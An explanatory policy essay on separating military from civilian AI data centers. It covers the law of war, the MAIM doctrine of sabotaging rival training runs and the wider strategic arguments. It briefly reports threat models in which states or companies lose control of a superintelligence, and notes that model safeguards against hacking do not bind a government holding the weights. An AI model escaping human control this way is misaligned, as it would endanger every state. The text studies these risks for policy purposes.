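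The argument is stronger for some workloads than for others. A ministry that can't match a hyperscaler's AI chips may still be able to store its files on its own servers, and if it rents chips, it can avoid buildings that serve hospitals. The argument also weakens with time, since a government with ten years to plan can buy chips and build a site. But Buzatu expects reliance on commercial systems to deepen because they are faster and better, so a state that waits may find separation harder each year. The fact that the law requires only feasible measures is a good reason to doubt that it already requires separate sites everywhere, but a weaker reason for a state that could afford such sites not to build them.

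### What an attacker can see

As with nuclear command systems, the attacker has to believe in the separation. This is difficult with a cloud because, as Buzatu explains, companies hide where jobs run for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell what a given building is processing. A ministry could move every military job off the campus and an enemy might still believe that some remained. The prevailing legal view is that an attacker in doubt must presume a building is civilian, but a commander who suspects that it is helping to direct enemy missiles may attack anyway.

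Declaring the military sites and letting a rival check them would address this uncertainty, but it would also reveal their locations to the enemy. Supporters of separation have to accept that the ministry will need to defend these sites or keep backups elsewhere.

Some attackers may not distinguish between military and civilian data centers. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that Iran or Russia is unlikely to respect the legal line between combatants and industry. After the Gulf strikes, an Iranian news agency named around 30 sites linked to American technology companies as legitimate targets because, it said, the companies had supplied the Israeli military. Moving military workloads out of a building would not protect it from attackers who target it because of who owns it.

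Still, governments that attack data centers seem to want a military reason. Iranian state television said the Gulf strikes were meant to identify how the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications that Russia and Ukraine have given for their attacks. Credible separation would make it harder to give a military reason for attacking a civilian site. It could also redirect an enemy with no respect for the law, as long as that enemy mainly wanted to weaken the armed forces and knew where their computing was. An enemy that wanted to damage the economy would still attack the civilian site.

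## The view that frontier AI training is itself a military activity

Suppose the defense ministry on the imagined campus moves its 50 megawatts of computing to a declared site of its own, as supporters of separation ask, and a rival is satisfied that no defense job remains on the campus. The campus still uses the other 950 megawatts to train a frontier model. If the rival mainly fears what that model will be able to do, the move will do little to reassure it.

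Some strategists think a rival would be right to worry about civilian AI training. They think training a capable enough model changes the balance of military power no matter who owns the chips, even if no soldier uses them. If so, separating military from civilian customers would leave the most dangerous project classified as civilian.

### Why a rival might sabotage a training run

The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. The paper is about superintelligence, which Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines as a system that exceeds human abilities "across all strategically important domains".

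An AI that did research better and faster than people would speed up military innovation of every kind and help build the next AI, whereas a new missile gives a state one advantage, which its rivals can study and try to counter. If only one state had such an AI, that state might develop reliable missile defenses, for example, or a way to track submarines, and either could leave a nuclear-armed rival unable to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this kind of lasting superiority a "strategic monopoly".

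The rival is no safer if the project fails, because a state in a hurry might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other state too. The rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects success or disaster, even if the project belongs to a private company with purely commercial aims.

A state could begin by using spies and hackers to quietly degrade a rival's training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center's computers, or bomb the data center and the power plants that supply it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of such attacks to discourage states from racing. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

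The threat works only if the rival notices the project in time, can set it back long enough to matter, and believes the victim won't strike back. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, but under MAIM the rival has to judge when a training run has gone too far, perhaps from patchy intelligence.

The argument is a forecast of how governments will behave, and there is little evidence so far to test it. The attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine came during wars that had begun for other reasons. Iran said it was concerned about the sites' support for military and intelligence work, which is the concern separation is meant to address.

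### A line drawn by capability

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large AI data centers in remote places. During the Cold War, the superpowers put many of their missile silos far from big cities, and the same practice would keep cities away from an attack on an AI project. Remote siting protects people who would otherwise live near a data center, but not people elsewhere who depend on its servers. It also doesn't require the ministry to move, since the imagined campus already complies if it is in a desert.

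The other recommendation is to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable uses of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections from one another. With better information, states would be less likely to attack a data center that only runs consumer services.

Both recommendations depend on what an AI project could do, not on who the customer is. On the imagined campus, a ministry that used its lease only to translate intercepted messages would probably be acceptable, and the company training the frontier model next door would not. Supporters of separate military data centers would accept the company and object to the ministry.

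A rival worried about capability would instead want frontier training separated from the everyday running of finished models, which would also be difficult. Modern War Institute estimates that serving users takes about half as much power as a training facility uses, so a site's size is only a rough guide to what it does. Training also now includes inference, because companies train models partly by running them to produce many answers and rewarding the good ones.

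Moving the ministry would still affect the risk of sabotage. The government could more easily recognize an attack on the campus as an attempt to stop the training run, but the rival would have less to fear from ordering one. Someone who wants the threat of sabotage to be credible might welcome this, though the company that owns the campus would not.

### Plans to stop a Chinese breakthrough

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the idea closer to military planning on August 27, 2026, with *Superpowers and AGI*. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. He considers what the United States and China would do if both were pursuing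 AGI, if one were about to get it, if only one had it, and if both had it.

Stokes recommends a simulated crisis in which officials would work out when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. He also wants the government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS's summary of the report does not mention strikes. The headlines about them, such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), came from the body of the report, where Stokes considers attacks on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive attacks before it is finished.

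Stokes treats military strikes as the last of several options. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage on sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French account of his work, reports that he acknowledges strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He asks officials to study strikes in advance but does not ask them to attack.

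As in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the targets are the sites used to develop a particular capability. A Chinese company's cluster could therefore be a target even if the company never let the military use its servers.

The Chinese news site Guancha condemned the idea of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure. Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, warned that China would answer with missiles against the American mainland, according to *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土* from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. Neither statement was official, but Hu's warning challenges MAIM's weakest assumption, that the victim would accept its loss. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike a data center on a guess, because nobody can know how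 it will be used in future.

### How the two governments describe AI

The US and Chinese governments both call AI strategic. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and that it should mobilize the whole country's resources and make China self-reliant in the field.

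American officials have since been more specific about military uses. *When AI runs the operations* (Kraprayoon and Ee) reports that the White House, in its March 2026 cyber strategy, promises to adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for both network defense and "disruption". According to The Washington Times (2026), Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told senators in April 2026 that the Chinese military values AI for finding targets and working out an adversary's intentions, and he thought it was right to do so.

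"Strategic" is broader than "military", however. Governments also use the word for ports, rare earth metals and chip factories. Fortune (2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, calls data a "strategic asset" because data centers will connect American aircraft, missiles and drones. His reason applies to ordinary cloud computing at least as well as to frontier training. If strategic importance made a data center military, few large data centers would count as civilian.

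The Action Plan contains better evidence that civilian clusters have a military use. It calls for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work, which is a form of separation. But it also directs the Defense Department to seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computing in a national emergency. A rival could confirm in peacetime that a commercial cluster had no military jobs and still expect the armed forces to take over a large part of it in a war.

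### Military capabilities without a military customer

A general-purpose model can acquire abilities of military value without any military workload. Hacking is the clearest example. A Just Security article on AI agents cites tests by the security firm Irregular in which frontier models scored almost zero on expert hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60% by late autumn. The article is about long campaigns such as the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese spies stayed inside government networks for months and copied millions of people's security clearance files.

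Hacking challenges are generally easier than real operations, in which defenders may notice an intruder and respond. Companies also train their public models to refuse such work, but these safeguards would not stop a government that had its own copy of the weights.

Codebreaking could raise the same problem. Suppose a company's model found a serious weakness in cryptography. Intelligence agencies would have an interest in using the weakness or keeping it secret, but removing every defense contract from the company's data centers would not have prevented the discovery.

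A strategic monopoly would require much more than this. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that no cyberattack has ever disabled an enemy's whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to try. It also expresses doubt that an AGI could reliably cross an air gap, the physical separation of a network from the internet. The break-in at South Korea's defense data center shows that networks meant to be air-gapped are sometimes left connected, but even a successful intrusion might not decide a war.

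### The case for calling training civilian

A training run produces a model that can help a hospital write letters or an army choose targets. People choose the use when they deploy the model, sometimes months after training and in another country. Someone who wants to control military AI could therefore regulate deployment instead of training.

Steel and electricity raise a similar problem. A mill may supply shipyards that build both tankers and destroyers, and the grid that powers barracks also powers everything else. States have fought over both industries in long wars, but nobody regards running a steel mill in peacetime as a military activity. If contributing to national power were enough to make an activity military, most of a modern economy would count as military.

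Hendrycks and his co-authors would answer that steel has never given one country a sudden and permanent lead. A country that falls behind in steel can see it happening and has years to respond, but it might have no time to respond to a rival's superintelligence. Whether frontier training differs in kind from steelmaking therefore depends largely on how big an advantage the first state to build superintelligence would gain and how long that advantage would last.

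Stokes himself cautions that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into useful products and weapons at an acceptable cost, and sometimes that might not work. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* goes further, arguing that China's pursuit of AI dominance is no existential threat to the United States, which has its own nuclear deterrent. It expects several centers of power to remain.

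Governments' beliefs about the advantage AGI would bring may matter as much as the advantage itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises run by the research organization RAND, in which participants advised a simulated US national security adviser during an AGI crisis. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response. A government could therefore treat a rival's training run as a military threat even if the model would not have given the rival such an advantage.

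*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to weaken that incentive by making the AI industry more resilient, so that an enemy has less to gain from attacking it. Frelinger and Mueller model this policy on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It resembles the dispersal that Acton prefers, and both have the advantage that they would work even if the two sides could not agree on what counts as military.

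### A training run under the law of war

The test under the law of war is narrower than the strategists' test. According to Just Security, it depends on a data center's present use or its "purpose", meaning its intended future use, not on the models the center trained in the past.

Unfinished commercial models are harder to classify. A manual on air warfare cited by Just Security requires a contribution to military action to be "actual and discernible". A model that an army might want one day would not meet that test. Legal authorities differ on how close the contribution must be to the fighting. A study group of the International Law Association requires a "proximate nexus", whereas the US Defense Department's manual says the contribution need not be direct or proximate. A frontier run is therefore somewhat easier to classify as military under the US manual, although it still excludes merely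 speculative advantages.

The emergency agreements that the White House wants are hard to classify. Just Security would count future military use only if it was practically certain, and an agreement that might never take effect probably doesn't meet that standard. That could change within hours if the government invoked the agreement.

MAIM fits poorly with the law on when a cluster may be attacked. Suppose an army orders a model during a war, and training takes 100 days. On day 99, the cluster is arguably in military use, so an enemy may lawfully attack it. By day 101, the weights have moved to the army's own servers, and the cluster is civilian again unless it keeps updating the model. If the army had not ordered the model, the enemy would have even less legal basis for attacking during training, although that is when an attack could do the most to prevent a strategic monopoly.

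In peacetime, a state would also need a legal basis for using force at all, which Just Security's analysis of how states fight does not cover. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and most international lawyers do not accept self-defense against a danger that is still remote. A strike on a training run would also start an armed conflict, as Iran's drones did with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Covert sabotage might not, but it would still need a legal justification.

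### Four criteria and three training runs

An agreement that treated some training as military would need a way to identify which training counts. It could use four criteria: who funds the training, what the developer intends, what data goes in, and what the finished model can do. Three hypothetical runs can test these criteria.

In the commercial run, a company uses the imagined campus's other 950 megawatts, or 475,000 chips, for 100 days to train a frontier model for sale to the public. The contract run is the same until day 50, when the company agrees to supply the finished model to the defense ministry. In the classified run, the ministry uses its own 25,000 chips for four days to fine-tune a small model on secret repair records, to help mechanics find faults in its vehicles.

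| Criterion | Commercial run | Contract run | Classified run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | Civilian | Civilian at first, then mixed | Military |
| What is intended | Civilian | Civilian at first, then mixed | Military |
| What data is used | Civilian | Civilian | Military |
| What the model can do | Military, if it can break into hardened networks | Same as the commercial run | Probably civilian |

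The repair model is military and the commercial model is civilian if they are classified by payment, intention or data, but classifying them by capability reverses both labels. This explains much of the disagreement over separation. A lawyer deciding which buildings an enemy may bomb has good reason to care about the repair model because it keeps vehicles in the field, while a strategist assessing which project could upset the balance of power can ignore it.

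The contract run is a problem for the payment and intention criteria. Under both, the run's classification changes on day 50, even though the chips, data and resulting weights are the same as they would have been without the contract. The situation is realistic, since in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which were already developing frontier models for other customers. A company could also avoid meeting either criterion by waiting until day 101 to sign.

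Training data is a steadier criterion because a contract doesn't change it. It is useful for deciding what belongs at a closed military site, since it identifies work that a ministry would want to keep secret anyway. But it would not flag a model that learned how to attack networks by training on public code and textbooks.

Capability is the criterion closest to what a rival fears, and using it would put the commercial and contract runs in the same category. But nobody can measure capability before the run. An inspector who relied on hacking scores from early 2025 would have badly underestimated the models that Irregular tested that autumn. Tests during training would help, but by then the developer may already have usable weights.

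Proposals for treaty limits on training commonly rely on the amount of computing, an imperfect substitute that an inspector could know in advance. The commercial run uses 47.5 million chip-days and the classified run uses 100,000, so any threshold between those figures would cover the company's model and exempt the ministry's.

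## The case for keeping military and civilian computing together

Defenders of shared computing would leave the ministry's 50 megawatts on the imagined campus. They usually argue that hyperscalers have newer chips than governments do, have far more of them and can supply them sooner. They could also argue that sharing protects the ministry's servers, because an enemy who can't destroy them without also cutting off banks and hospitals, or provoking another country, may leave them alone. A defense minister could easily accept the first argument and still be appalled by the second.

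### Israel's reasons for using commercial clouds

Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the unit that processes data for the whole Israeli army, explained the army's reasons in some detail in a July 2024 lecture near Tel Aviv. The news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained a recording, and their investigation appears in Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*.

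Dembinsky said the army already had an "operational cloud" on its own servers, with programs for marking bombing targets and watching live drone footage. When the ground invasion of Gaza began in late October 2023, so many soldiers joined the system that it overloaded. The army switched on every spare server in its warehouses and set up another data center, but it still didn't have enough capacity. By her account, it then turned to civilian companies.

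A security source said that one intelligence system crashed because it had 30 times as many users as before. On a commercial cloud, the source said, an army could pay a million dollars and get a thousand more servers. A contractor who helped units move to the cloud said that the army used to wait months or years for a new service on its own machines.

Dembinsky thought the companies' AI services mattered even more than the extra servers. The army was keeping billions of audio recordings, and intelligence officers wanted speech-to-text software that the companies had already developed. By July 2024 the army had stored more than 13.6 petabytes with a single provider, according to RUSI's *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO*.

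Other armies also need computing on this scale. RUSI, a British defense institute, describes Ukraine's DELTA system, which combines reports from sensors, soldiers and satellites and helps to direct drones and artillery. DELTA runs on public clouds and needs more than 20,000 servers, while the private cloud that serves Finland's government has about 12,000. A country of Finland's size could hardly build a system like DELTA from the servers its government already has, especially during a war.

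Some of the Israeli sources had reason to favor commercial cloud services, since the contractor sells cloud migration and Dembinsky was speaking at an industry conference. Still, her account of the warehouse servers is good evidence for the capability argument, because it describes the army first trying to do without the companies.

The Israeli case is weaker evidence for putting everything on a shared cloud, because Israel did not do that. The army said it had kept classified information and attack systems on its internal cloud. The investigation contradicts part of this account, finding that military intelligence kept some surveillance data with Amazon. Three sources said the data had provided supplementary information before airstrikes, but defense sources called its operational value "negligible" compared with that of the internal systems.

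Israel has planned a cloud called Sirius, built on infrastructure from the large cloud companies, that would serve only the army and the defense ministry and have no connection to the internet. Microsoft already offers AI transcription and translation tools that customers can run on their own disconnected servers. A former senior officer told +972 and Local Call that such arrangements allow a lot of progress but can't do everything the public cloud can. So an army can buy much of the companies' technology without sharing their data centers, but it can't use their spare capacity that way, and the Israeli army ran out of its own in 2023.

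Relying on a company has its own military risk, because the company can cut off service, as Microsoft has already done to one Israeli intelligence unit. The Israel Democracy Institute warns that brigades could suddenly lose the ability to coordinate if a company disabled software used for targeting or logistics. The institute argues that Israel's $1.2 billion Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon does not remove this risk, because the companies' terms of use still apply. An army may also find it hard to leave a provider. Avi Dadon, who used to run the defense ministry's purchasing, said that returning to the army's own servers was almost impossible because the army would have to start deleting the data it had accumulated.

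### Borrowing chips in an emergency

Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that the military keep most classified work separate in peacetime and share commercial chips in a crisis (*The US military needs a commercial backup plan*, The Hill, April 2026).

Carroll expects armies to retrain AI models as battlefield conditions change, which can take thousands of chips. American classified data centers are typically on military bases, staffed only by US citizens, and physically separated from commercial networks. The government is adding chips to them, but Carroll thinks a stockpile sized for a war would sit idle between crises and force the government to bid against companies for scarce chips, and that it might still be too small in a war with China.

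She proposes instead that the government define in advance the emergency conditions under which it could temporarily run classified jobs on the chips in commercial data centers. Software would control who could see the data and would remove it when the job ended. Google already protects sensitive but unclassified government information in a similar way. Classified work would need new rules, because current ones confine it to dedicated environments under government control.

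Carroll would model the contracts on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lets the US military call on commercial aircraft in an emergency without owning them. She also wants the government to fund research into processing classified data without storing it permanently outside government control. She concedes that software controls are not foolproof, that commercial sites have weaker physical security, and that foreign nationals may work there. But she thinks the risk may be worth taking if it means retraining an important model in days instead of weeks.

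Suppose a retraining job would take four weeks on the ministry's 25,000 chips in the imagined campus. If the ministry borrowed 75,000 more from the rest of the campus, the job would take one week, ignoring coordination losses. Buying those 75,000 chips in advance would cost $3 billion, assuming $40,000 each including installation. That is less than a tenth of what the Defense Department plans to spend on its low-orbit satellite network through fiscal year 2029. The United States could afford the chips, even though they would need replacing every few years. A smaller country might not be able to, which would make Carroll's argument stronger there.

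How much borrowing helps also depends on the size of the job. Fine-tuning a small model, like the one for vehicle mechanics in the earlier example, might take the ministry's own chips only a few days. Borrowing helps most when an army has to retrain a very large model or suddenly has many more users to serve.

Commercial chips are in use during peacetime. CNAS (2026) wrote in May that American AI companies couldn't get as many as they wanted. This supports Carroll's point that a government stockpile would compete with industry. The shortage also means that in an emergency the military would displace paying customers or interrupt a training run. Carroll calls the cost of preparing "modest", and it may be, but using the arrangement could cost much more.

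The proposal would complicate a verified separation agreement. Software that leaves nothing behind after a classified job protects the ministry's secrets, but it also removes traces that a foreign inspector might look for. The parties could agree to an exception for emergencies, but that is when each would most want to know where the other's military computing was.

### Spreading the work over many sites

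Supporters of commercial clouds also say that work spread over many data centers survives attack better than work at a few dedicated ones. RUSI, for example, argues that if Ukraine loses one data center, the DELTA system can use capacity in another.

The main evidence is Ukraine's experience at the start of Russia's 2022 invasion. Until a week before the invasion, the government ran all its computing on its own premises, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Ukraine conflict is 'the first hybrid war'*. Then 16 of its 17 ministries moved to the cloud within days. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* credits this move with sustaining civil and military operations after Russia fired a cruise missile at the government's data center. Microsoft hosted some of the data and sells cloud services, so it has an interest in drawing this lesson, but the sequence of events supports it.

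Ukraine moved its computing from a few sites to many, from its own servers to commercial ones, and from a country under attack to countries that Russia was not attacking. Because these changes happened together, the case doesn't show that mixing military and civilian computing protected anything. The change of country may have provided most of the protection. Since 2017, Estonia has kept backups of government systems at a facility in Luxembourg in case its government is forced into exile, and these backups don't depend on a commercial cloud.

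A ministry could likewise spread its work over many small sites of its own, much as Acton would scatter missile-warning sensors over many satellites, but the commercial cloud would still have the advantage of spare capacity. Suppose the ministry ran 2,500 chips at each of ten bases. An attack on one base would remove a tenth of its computing, which it could not replace unless it had bought extra chips. If it instead rented 2,500 chips at each of ten commercial campuses, an attack on one campus would also remove a tenth, but the other nine would have 4.5 million chips between them and could replace the loss with fewer than one in a thousand of those.

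This works for storage and inference but less well for large training runs, and companies are concentrating their chips in fewer places. Modern War Institute lists planned American campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts and warns that a few dozen such sites could come to support a large part of the economy. A ministry that rented training space at one of them would be moving to a more conspicuous target.

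*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a modeling study of attacks on AI infrastructure, finds that a few dozen sites hold most of a country's AI computing. It estimates that destroying even 90% of that computing would do little to delay AI development, because companies add more computing each year than they did the year before. Attacking chip factories as well would cause a longer delay, but the country's government could recover nearly all of the lost time by giving 90% of the surviving chips to its leading AI company.

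These results depend on uncertain forecasts, and on the assumption that the country keeps building at the same pace after the attack. They also measure delays in months and years, while an army that loses its target-selection software may care about the next few hours. But they suggest that a country's resilience comes largely from the total number of chips it can commandeer, and it can commandeer them after an attack even if it kept its military and civilian computing apart beforehand.

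### Civilians as a shield

According to the protection argument, the prospect of civilian harm deters attacks. If military jobs share a data center with hospital records and payment systems, an enemy has to accept more harm to civilians to stop those jobs. The attack may also harm people in other countries who rely on the data center and raise the risk of a wider war.

A simple model shows when keeping military and civilian computing together might deter an attack. An attacker strikes a site if the gain exceeds the weight it gives to the civilian harm. Suppose first that the sites are separate. Destroying the civilian site would bring a gain of 2 and a weighted harm of 4, so the attacker spares it. Destroying the military site would bring a gain of 6 and a weighted harm of 1, so the attacker strikes it.

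Now suppose that one mixed site does the work of both. Destroying it brings a gain of 8 and causes civilian harm of 5. An attacker who weighs gain and harm equally strikes, and civilians lose services that the attacker would have spared at a separate site. An attacker who counts civilian harm double compares 8 with 10 and leaves the mixed site alone. The result depends on how heavily the attacker weighs civilian harm.

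| Weight given to civilian harm | If the sites are separate | If the site is mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Attacks both | Attacks |
| 0.5 to 1.6 | Attacks only the military site | Attacks |
| 1.6 to 6 | Attacks only the military site | Holds back |
| Above 6 | Attacks neither | Holds back |

Mixing changes the outcome in the two middle rows. Against an attacker with a weight between 0.5 and 1.6, it raises the harm to civilians from 1 to 5. Against one with a weight between 1.6 and 6, it saves the military site and reduces the harm to civilians from 1 to 0. The armed forces get nearly all of the benefit when mixing protects the site, but civilians suffer most of the harm when it fails.

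Civilian use protects a shared site only if the attacker cares about harming civilians, and a government is unlikely to know exactly how much its enemy cares. To an enemy that wants to disrupt civilian life, a mixed site is a better target. The Modern War Institute lists the harm to every organization that relies on a data center among the reasons to attack one.

The attacker's view of the law can also weaken the protection that civilian services give a mixed site. The United States and Israel don't count damage to the civilian parts of a building if nobody can attack the military part separately. Suppose that only 1 of the 5 units of harm at the mixed site still counts, the harm to people nearby. Even an attacker who doubled that figure would compare 8 with 2 and strike. Just Security notes that on either view of the law, the attacker must still consider foreseeable indirect deaths and injuries,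 such as those from the loss of critical medical services. So banking and shopping services would do very little to protect the site from an attacker who follows the American reading, but hospital services might do more.

The attacker also has to know that the hospital depends on the building, which is unlikely while cloud companies keep secret where jobs run. A government that wanted vital services to shield the building would have to publicize which ones depended on it, and that would tell other enemies where to do the most damage.

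Backups, by contrast, reduce the gain from an attack. If the ministry can move its jobs elsewhere at once, the military part of the gain at the mixed site might fall from 6 to 1, making the total gain 3. An attacker who counts harm at face value would then hold back, because the gain of 3 is less than the harm of 5. A ministry can get this benefit by keeping copies at its own sites, without placing them next to civilians.

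### The risk of a wider war

The risk of escalation could deter even an attacker who doesn't care about harming civilians. If a data center running military workloads also houses a foreign company's servers or a cluster that its owner considers vital, destroying it may draw another country into the conflict or provoke a much larger response.

Gulf governments held a version of this idea before the 2026 war with Iran. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* reported that they hoped to become such important partners to American AI companies that Washington would protect them. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies". Semafor described the idea as untested and said that Qatar and Saudi Arabia had arguably won their recent US security agreements through ordinary lobbying.

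In *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Kody McKinley, a veteran of US Army special operations, makes a related argument from the American side. He thinks American-backed data centers in the Gulf are taking over some of the quiet work that military bases used to do. He wants the United States to use them for influence by attaching conditions to chips and cloud services. He does not propose using them as a shield, and warns that they are themselves targets.

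Both arguments rely on American property and interests for protection, and neither requires mixing military and civilian jobs. Both still work only if an enemy believes that damaging the data center would bring in a stronger power. Iran attacked Amazon's sites anyway, though the threat of drawing in the United States had little force by then because the two countries were already at war.

In CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Joseph Farsakh writes that advisers in the Gulf now wonder whether alignment with the United States made their countries safer or made them targets. He notes that Iran attacked the United Arab Emirates, which had tied itself most openly to the United States and Israel, more fiercely than Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. The comparison is suggestive, but it is little evidence about data centers in particular, because the Emirates had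 military and intelligence ties as well as commercial ones.

The sources also disagree about whether the Gulf sites hosted both military and civilian workloads. CSIS states that the Amazon infrastructure hosting Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American operations. Responsible Statecraft makes the same claim, citing reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to identify targets. But Amazon has data centers in many countries, and Just Security found no public information that any military used the ones Iran struck. Nothing published establishes that the Gulf attacks tested whether combining military and civilian workloads protects a site from attack.

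### Has a state mixed them on purpose?

Mixing military and civilian computing can protect a military site even if nobody intended it to. But intent matters legally, and it matters to a rival judging whether the other side would ever agree to separate them.

The best-documented dispute about intent concerns nuclear weapons. Russia keeps missile submarines and strategic bombers at the same bases as ordinary ships and aircraft, so an enemy attacking the conventional forces might also destroy nuclear ones. An outsider could reasonably suspect that Russia arranged its bases this way to deter such attacks. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) presents the views of Russian and Chinese specialists. Its Russian contributors say that the Soviet Union and later Russia put the forces together for economic and administrative reasons, and deny that deterrence was the aim.

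The Chinese contributors also deny that China mixed its forces for protection, but say it is now reluctant to give up that protection. Bahney and Péczeli cite this volume for their similar view of China, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The contributors relied partly on anonymous interviews with officials, whose governments would have reason to deny mixing forces for protection. The claim that China is now reluctant is more convincing than the denials because it doesn't flatter China.

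China's case suggests that a state's reasons for keeping its nuclear and conventional forces mixed can differ from its reasons for mixing them in the first place. Bahney and Péczeli add that major powers want rivals to believe that attacking a shared base could lead to nuclear war, but also want the freedom not to escalate if such an attack came. A rival that understands this may not be deterred. Bahney and Péczeli think Russia would probably recognize that an attack on a mainly conventional base did not necessarily mean a nuclear attack was coming.

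In computing, the evidence points mostly to ordinary motives for mixing military and civilian systems. *Migrating the state into corporate clouds*, an academic study of Israel's Nimbus contract, describes a plan to move "the entire Israeli state" into six corporate data centers. The government intended this to include the army, and each company had to place its three sites at least 25 kilometers apart. Israeli officials and contractors talk about storage, AI services and keeping data out of reach of foreign courts, although an enemy might see the arrangement as a shield. The army also says it keeps its attack systems on its own servers. A state that wanted to hide behind civilians would have more reason to put its most valuable military systems in the shared buildings.

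Ukraine comes closer to deliberately seeking protection for its military computing. It has opened the way to running DELTA abroad, where RUSI says the system would be safer from Russian attack. Part of that safety would come from Russia's reluctance to strike another country. However, a separate Ukrainian military data center in Poland would have the same protection, so the example supports hosting military systems abroad more than mixing them with civilian ones.

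It is hard to prove that a government is deliberately using civilians as a shield, because cost and convenience will usually be enough to explain a shared cloud. Better evidence would be that the government turned down a cheaper separate site, or chose buildings because hospitals used them. A refusal to separate would prove little, since a government could refuse simply because leaving is difficult, as Dadon remarked.

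### The legal objections

Additional Protocol I forbids warring parties from using the presence of civilians to shield military objectives from attack. The Red Cross also regards the ban on human shields as customary law, which would bind states that never joined the treaty. A commander who deliberately placed a military server hall beneath an apartment building to deter bombing would violate the ban.

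The ban on human shields is harder to apply to a shared cloud. It concerns the use of civilians' presence, and the civilians who depend on a data center may live hundreds of miles away. A lawyer could argue that using their bank records for protection does not use their presence. The ban also concerns deliberate shielding, so a ministry that chose a hyperscaler to get access to its chips would have a good defense. The duty of passive precautions fills part of this gap because it requires the ministry to keep its jobs away from hospital systems where feasible, regardless of motive.

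The treaty still requires an attacker to weigh the harm to civilians when the other side shields itself unlawfully, so a state that breaks the rule may benefit from its enemy's obedience to the law. This is one reason to forbid such shielding even where it would work.

Under the treaty, states must also avoid, where feasible, putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Remote siting of AI projects under MAIM follows the same logic. In the United States, companies plan to build 67% of new data centers in rural areas, but the Modern War Institute attributes this to cheaper energy. An attack on a remote campus would endanger few people nearby. If an enemy also follows the American and Israeli reading of the law, and so ignores the civilian servers inside, it may find very little civilian harm to count when considering an attack on a remote mixed campus.

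## The view that all large clusters should be monitored, military ones included

People who design agreements to limit AI development would put the whole imagined campus under inspection. They care how much a cluster computes and what kind of model it produces, and an army could train a dangerous model just as a company could. If the ministry moved its 25,000 chips to an army base, they would want inspectors to monitor the chips there.

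Like the strategists who proposed MAIM, supporters of this view judge an AI project by what it could produce. But they would rather have states agree on limits and check one another's compliance than rely mainly on the threat of sabotage.

The case for monitoring military clusters is simplest when the feared outcome is an accident, because an army could lose control of a superintelligence as easily as a company could. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* because they think developers may build a superintelligence that nobody can control and that could kill everyone.

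Exempting military clusters would also make cheating easy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a state that wants to break an agreement will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors can't look inside military data centers, good checks everywhere else won't help much. The state might not even need to build a new site, since it could transfer part of a company's cluster to the defense ministry.

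### What the main proposals ask of armies

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Runs of more than 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Further training of a finished model would have its own limit of 10²³ operations.

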